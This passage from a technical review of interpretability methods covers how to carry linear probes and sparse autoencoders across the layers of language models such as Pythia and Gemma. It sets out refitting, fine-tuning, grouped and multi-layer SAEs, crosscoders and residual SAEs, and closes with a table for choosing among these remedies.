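Anyone who still has the original labelled texts can run them through the model again and fit a new probe at the target layer, since the labels apply to the texts and stay the same at every layer. This usually takes seconds or minutes. It is normally the best option for a probe because it corrects for a shift, a rotation and a change in noise together. Copying the old probe's scores makes sense mainly when the labels are unavailable.

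With few labels, one can penalise the distance from the old weights:

loss(w) + λ‖w − w_old‖²

The weights can be refit at the new layer with a penalty, scaled by λ, for moving away from the old weights. A large λ keeps the old weights nearly unchanged, a small one gives an ordinary refit, and λ is chosen using validation data. The activations at both layers should first be put in the same units. The penalty helps if the direction has turned slightly between layers, but if the direction has reversed, the penalty pulls the new weights the wrong way.

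A refitted probe may also detect something different from the original, as the truth probes from different layers did on negated statements. To check, one can test both probes on a second dataset, and can also correlate the original probe's scores at the source layer with the refitted probe's scores at the target layer within each class. If both probes detect the same thing, the same examples should tend to be difficult for both.

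### Fine-tuning a neighbouring layer's autoencoder

Starting again costs much more for an SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues used a billion tokens to train each of their SAEs for Pythia-160M from scratch. They then tried starting from a neighbouring layer's finished SAE and continuing on the new layer's activations, with a third of the original learning rate. Forward initialisation starts from the preceding layer's SAE and backward initialisation from the following layer's. They fine-tuned for up to 500 million tokens and measured the share of the gap that this closed:

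(score after fine-tuning − frozen score) / (score of the layer's own SAE − frozen score)

The score is the cross-entropy loss score, and a share of 1 means that the fine-tuned SAE matches one trained from scratch. Results for six of the layers, counting from 0, were:

| Target layer | Forward, 100M tokens | Forward, 500M tokens | Backward, 100M tokens | Backward, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
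| 1 | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.005 | 1.052 | 1.098 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| 8 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.939 | 0.976 |

The two results for layers 5 and 6 are low because each layer's frozen SAE already worked almost as well on the other layer, leaving little gap to close. In every other case, training on 100 million tokens closed at least 80% of the gap, and the next 400 million added at most a few points. There is no comparison with a new SAE after its first 100 million tokens of training. If a new SAE also does well by that point, the inherited weights contribute less than these results suggest.

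Without the two low results, forward and backward initialisation each closed about 94% of the gap after 100 million tokens. Ghilardi and colleagues still found backward initialisation better on reconstruction overall, probably because SAEs transfer better to preceding layers and so start from a higher score. Forward initialisation did better on direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each latent pushes the output towards the right answer over a wrong one. On 64 handwritten prompts, forward SAEs scored higher than the layers' own SAEs, and backward SAEs scored lower.

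Training six SAEs from scratch and fine-tuning the other six for 100 million tokens each takes 6.6 billion tokens, 45% fewer than the 12 billion needed to train all twelve from scratch. Fine-tuning for 500 million tokens each lowers the reduction to 25%. The paper's main text instead gives 42% for forward and 46% for backward initialisation. If the neighbouring layer's SAE already exists, fine-tuning it for 100 million tokens takes 90% fewer tokens than training a new one from scratch.

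The last layer is a poor starting point for fine-tuning an SAE to work at another layer. Ghilardi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned SAE's decoder directions with those of an SAE trained from scratch at the same layer, and the similarity was much lower for the SAE that started from the last layer's weights. Yet that SAE, at layer 10 in the table, closed 94 to 98% of the loss gap, so the difference would not have shown up in a reconstruction check alone.

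Many latents also keep their meaning through fine-tuning, especially the most interpretable ones. Latent 949 of the layer 8 SAE kept its index and still responded to similar text after fine-tuning for layers 7 and 9. This makes latents easy to follow from layer to layer, but it may prevent the SAE from learning features specific to its new layer. It also weakens any claim that two layers share a feature, since the second SAE started with a copy of the first SAE's latent. Training an SAE from scratch at even one of the target layers would provide a check.

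### Training one autoencoder for several layers

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, train a single SAE for each group of similar layers. They measure how far apart two layers are by the angle between their activations at the same token:

d = (1/π) arccos( h(i)·h(j) / (‖h(i)‖ ‖h(j)‖) )

and average this over 10 million tokens. Activations pointing the same way have a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones 0.5, so 0.2 corresponds to 36 degrees. Starting with every layer on its own, the method repeatedly merges the two groups that would form the tightest new group, judged by its two most distant layers.

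To choose the number of groups, Ghilardi and colleagues take the largest distance within each group and average these values over the groups. They use the smallest number of groups that keeps the average below 0.2, since reconstruction worsened faster beyond that point. Because the threshold applies to the average, individual pairs can exceed it. For Pythia-160M, this gives five pairs of neighbouring layers and one layer alone. The average is 0.179, but the lone layer contributes zero, so the five pairs average about 0.215. The averages for successive groupings imply that layers 7 and 8 share an SAE even though the distance between them is about 0.25, or 45 degrees.

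Angular distance compares whole activations, not the directions of individual features. A layer that adds a lot of new content can rotate the activation by a large angle even if every existing feature keeps its direction. In Pythia-160M, layers 5 and 6 are slightly further apart on this measure than layers 0 and 1, even though the frozen SAEs from layers 5 and 6 were nearly interchangeable.

Each group's SAE trains on a billion activations, drawn at random from the group's layers. The table compares these SAEs with smaller ones trained separately for every layer at the same total cost:

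| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| FVU, grouped | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| FVU, smaller separate SAEs | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Rise in loss, grouped | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
| Rise in loss, smaller separate SAEs | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |
| Compute saved against full-size separate SAEs | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Compared with full-size SAEs for every layer, grouping raised FVU by about 0.015 and the loss by about 0.6 percentage points. Dividing the layers into equal groups worked almost as well as clustering them by angle, and in Pythia-160M it raised the loss less (5.40%). So most of the benefit seems to come from sharing SAEs between neighbouring layers, regardless of how the groups are chosen. The last layer needs its own SAE because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern.

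Lawson and colleagues trained a single multi-layer SAE on activations from every layer. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was between 0.08 and 0.11, comparable to that of single-layer SAEs. Replacing activations with its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in those models, but by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B. The multi-layer SAE has fewer parameters than a set of SAEs with one for each layer, but training it takes about as much compute as training the separate SAEs on the same tokens.

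Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over layers. Across 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer where a single latent was active was 54 to 88% of the variance for all latents together. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10% of its variance across all tokens. A latent might therefore fire at layer 3 on one token and at layer 7 on another, but rarely at both layers on the same token.

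This is evidence that latents don't simply switch on and stay on, but it doesn't show that a feature's direction rotates. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each activation, so a feature ranked 20th drops out if 20 stronger ones appear, even if its own direction and strength stay the same. Checking the encoder values before this selection would distinguish rotation from outranking, since an outranked latent would still have a high value.

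Two further tests leave the question open. Few latents had close neighbours in the dictionary, whereas many would if the SAE had learned a slightly different copy of each feature for every layer. But this test could easily miss copies of a feature that had rotated by 75 degrees, because their cosine similarity would be only 0.26. Tuned-lens translators, which should undo some basis drift, spread a latent's activity over more layers for a single token, but across many tokens they reduced the spread to about 40% of the total variance.

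### Separate decoders, or only what is new

If a feature turns with depth, no single decoder direction fits it at every layer. A crosscoder, a design from 2024, gives each latent its own direction at each layer but only one strength for all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, write it as

z = act( Σ E(l)ᵀ h(l) + b )

ĥ(l) = D(l) z + b(l)

where the sum runs over layers. The cosine between a latent's columns in D(l) and D(m) estimates how far its direction turns between the two layers. The drawback is that the encoder needs activations from all the layers at once, so a crosscoder can't serve as a tool for one layer.

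Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers in each of four models, using 300 to 500 million tokens. To measure a latent's spread, they assigned it a value at each layer and divided the sum of these values by the largest, which gives 8 for an even spread and 1 for a single layer. The average spread in Pythia-410M was above 7 when the values were the lengths of the decoder vectors, but only about 2 when they were the changes in the latent's strength from deleting one layer's input at a time.

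They interpret the second figure as a failure to learn features that span layers, and the least spread-out latents did tend to detect surface patterns such as digits. But deletion measures which layers a latent reads from, and decoder lengths measure which layers it writes to. A value of 2 doesn't mean that features last for only two layers, because a latent could detect a lasting feature at the layer where it is clearest and still reconstruct it at all eight.

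Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from shared low-rank factors and hides each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training. Together these changes roughly doubled the second measure, but the shared factors alone did not change it. On six text-classification tasks in Pythia-410M, the average F1 score was 47 for the standard crosscoder, 65 for separate SAEs, 68 for the fmxcoder and 74 for an fmxcoder trained without hiding layer inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, the fmxcoder's squared reconstruction error was 2.07, lower than the standard crosscoder's 3.29 but higher than the separate SAEs' 1.58. Each result comes from a single training run.

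*ReSAE* (May 2026) instead removes whatever an earlier layer already predicts. It fits an affine map from one chosen layer to the next and trains the later SAE on the remainder:

r = h(later) − A h(earlier) − c

The method reconstructs the later activation by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the later SAE's output. In Pythia-1.4B, with four layers spaced six apart, this explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs did (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%). It can still increase the loss less than ordinary SAEs do when reconstructions replace the activations at all the chosen layers in one pass. In Gemma-2-9B, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, the method had the smaller increase only with 160 or more active latents per layer.

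Some of this advantage may come from using more active latents, since the reconstruction at the fourth chosen layer draws on those of all four SAEs, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs usually did better when the task was to delete latents tied to a misleading cue without harming the rest of a classifier.

### Training the model to keep one direction

The most expensive remedy is to change the model until one classifier works at every depth. One adds that classifier's error at each layer to the model's ordinary training loss:

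L = L_ordinary + α Σ loss(w·h(l) + b, y)

Because w and b are the same across layers, training favours representing the property y along one direction with one threshold. Some early-exit models, which can stop partway through to save time, take this approach to next-token prediction by using one output layer at several depths.

Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra linear classifiers at a chosen layer. The classifiers predicted which of 64 chosen words were present. A newly fitted probe then reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without this training. The ordinary loss rose by 0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.034. The experiment does not show whether one classifier can work at every layer.

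The check needs a new probe because the trained classifier can reduce its error without detecting the words. With 512 words, most of them absent from any given text, a classifier did this by always predicting "absent", and a new probe could not detect any of the words. Balancing the "present" and "absent" classes fixed this but raised the ordinary loss by 0.14 to 0.20.

The training signal should also come from outside the model. When Dingeto trained activations to match their own reconstructions, probes could no longer read some of the information they had read before, although the model predicted text as well as it had. A loss that only pulled neighbouring layers' activations together might have the same effect. Even with outside labels, the model could learn two copies of the property, one that the classifier reads and another that the model uses in its own computation. Steering along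 w at several layers would test this.

### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on what has failed, what data are available and how many layers need a tool.

| Situation | Remedy | Data needed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probe's answer matters, and the source layer is available | Keep reading the source layer | None | None beyond the probe's original tests |
| The probe ranks examples well but its threshold is wrong | Reset the offset and scale | Unlabelled activations, or a few hundred labels | False-positive rate and accuracy on new examples |
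| The probe ranks badly and there are no labels | Copy its source-layer scores, or fit an affine map | Paired activations | Compare with a rotation alone, and with a refitted probe if a few labels turn up |
| The probe ranks badly and there are labels | Refit it | The original labelled texts | A second dataset where likely substitutes for the property disagree with it |
| One layer needs an SAE and a neighbour has one | Fine-tune the neighbour's SAE | About 100 million tokens | Loss, FVU and the overlap with an SAE trained from scratch |
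| Most layers need SAEs and compute is short | Train one SAE per group of neighbouring layers, with a separate one for the last | About a billion activations per group | FVU and loss at each layer separately |
| The aim is to follow features whose directions change | Train a crosscoder | Hundreds of millions of tokens, with activations from every layer | Delete each layer's input in turn |
| Reconstructions must replace several layers at once | Train SAEs on what an affine map leaves unexplained | 500,000 tokens for the maps and 500 million for the SAEs | Loss with all layers replaced, at an equal total number of active latents |
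| One fixed classifier must work at many depths, and retraining the model is acceptable | Add the classifier's error to the training loss | Labels and further model training | New probes at every layer, and the model's ordinary loss |
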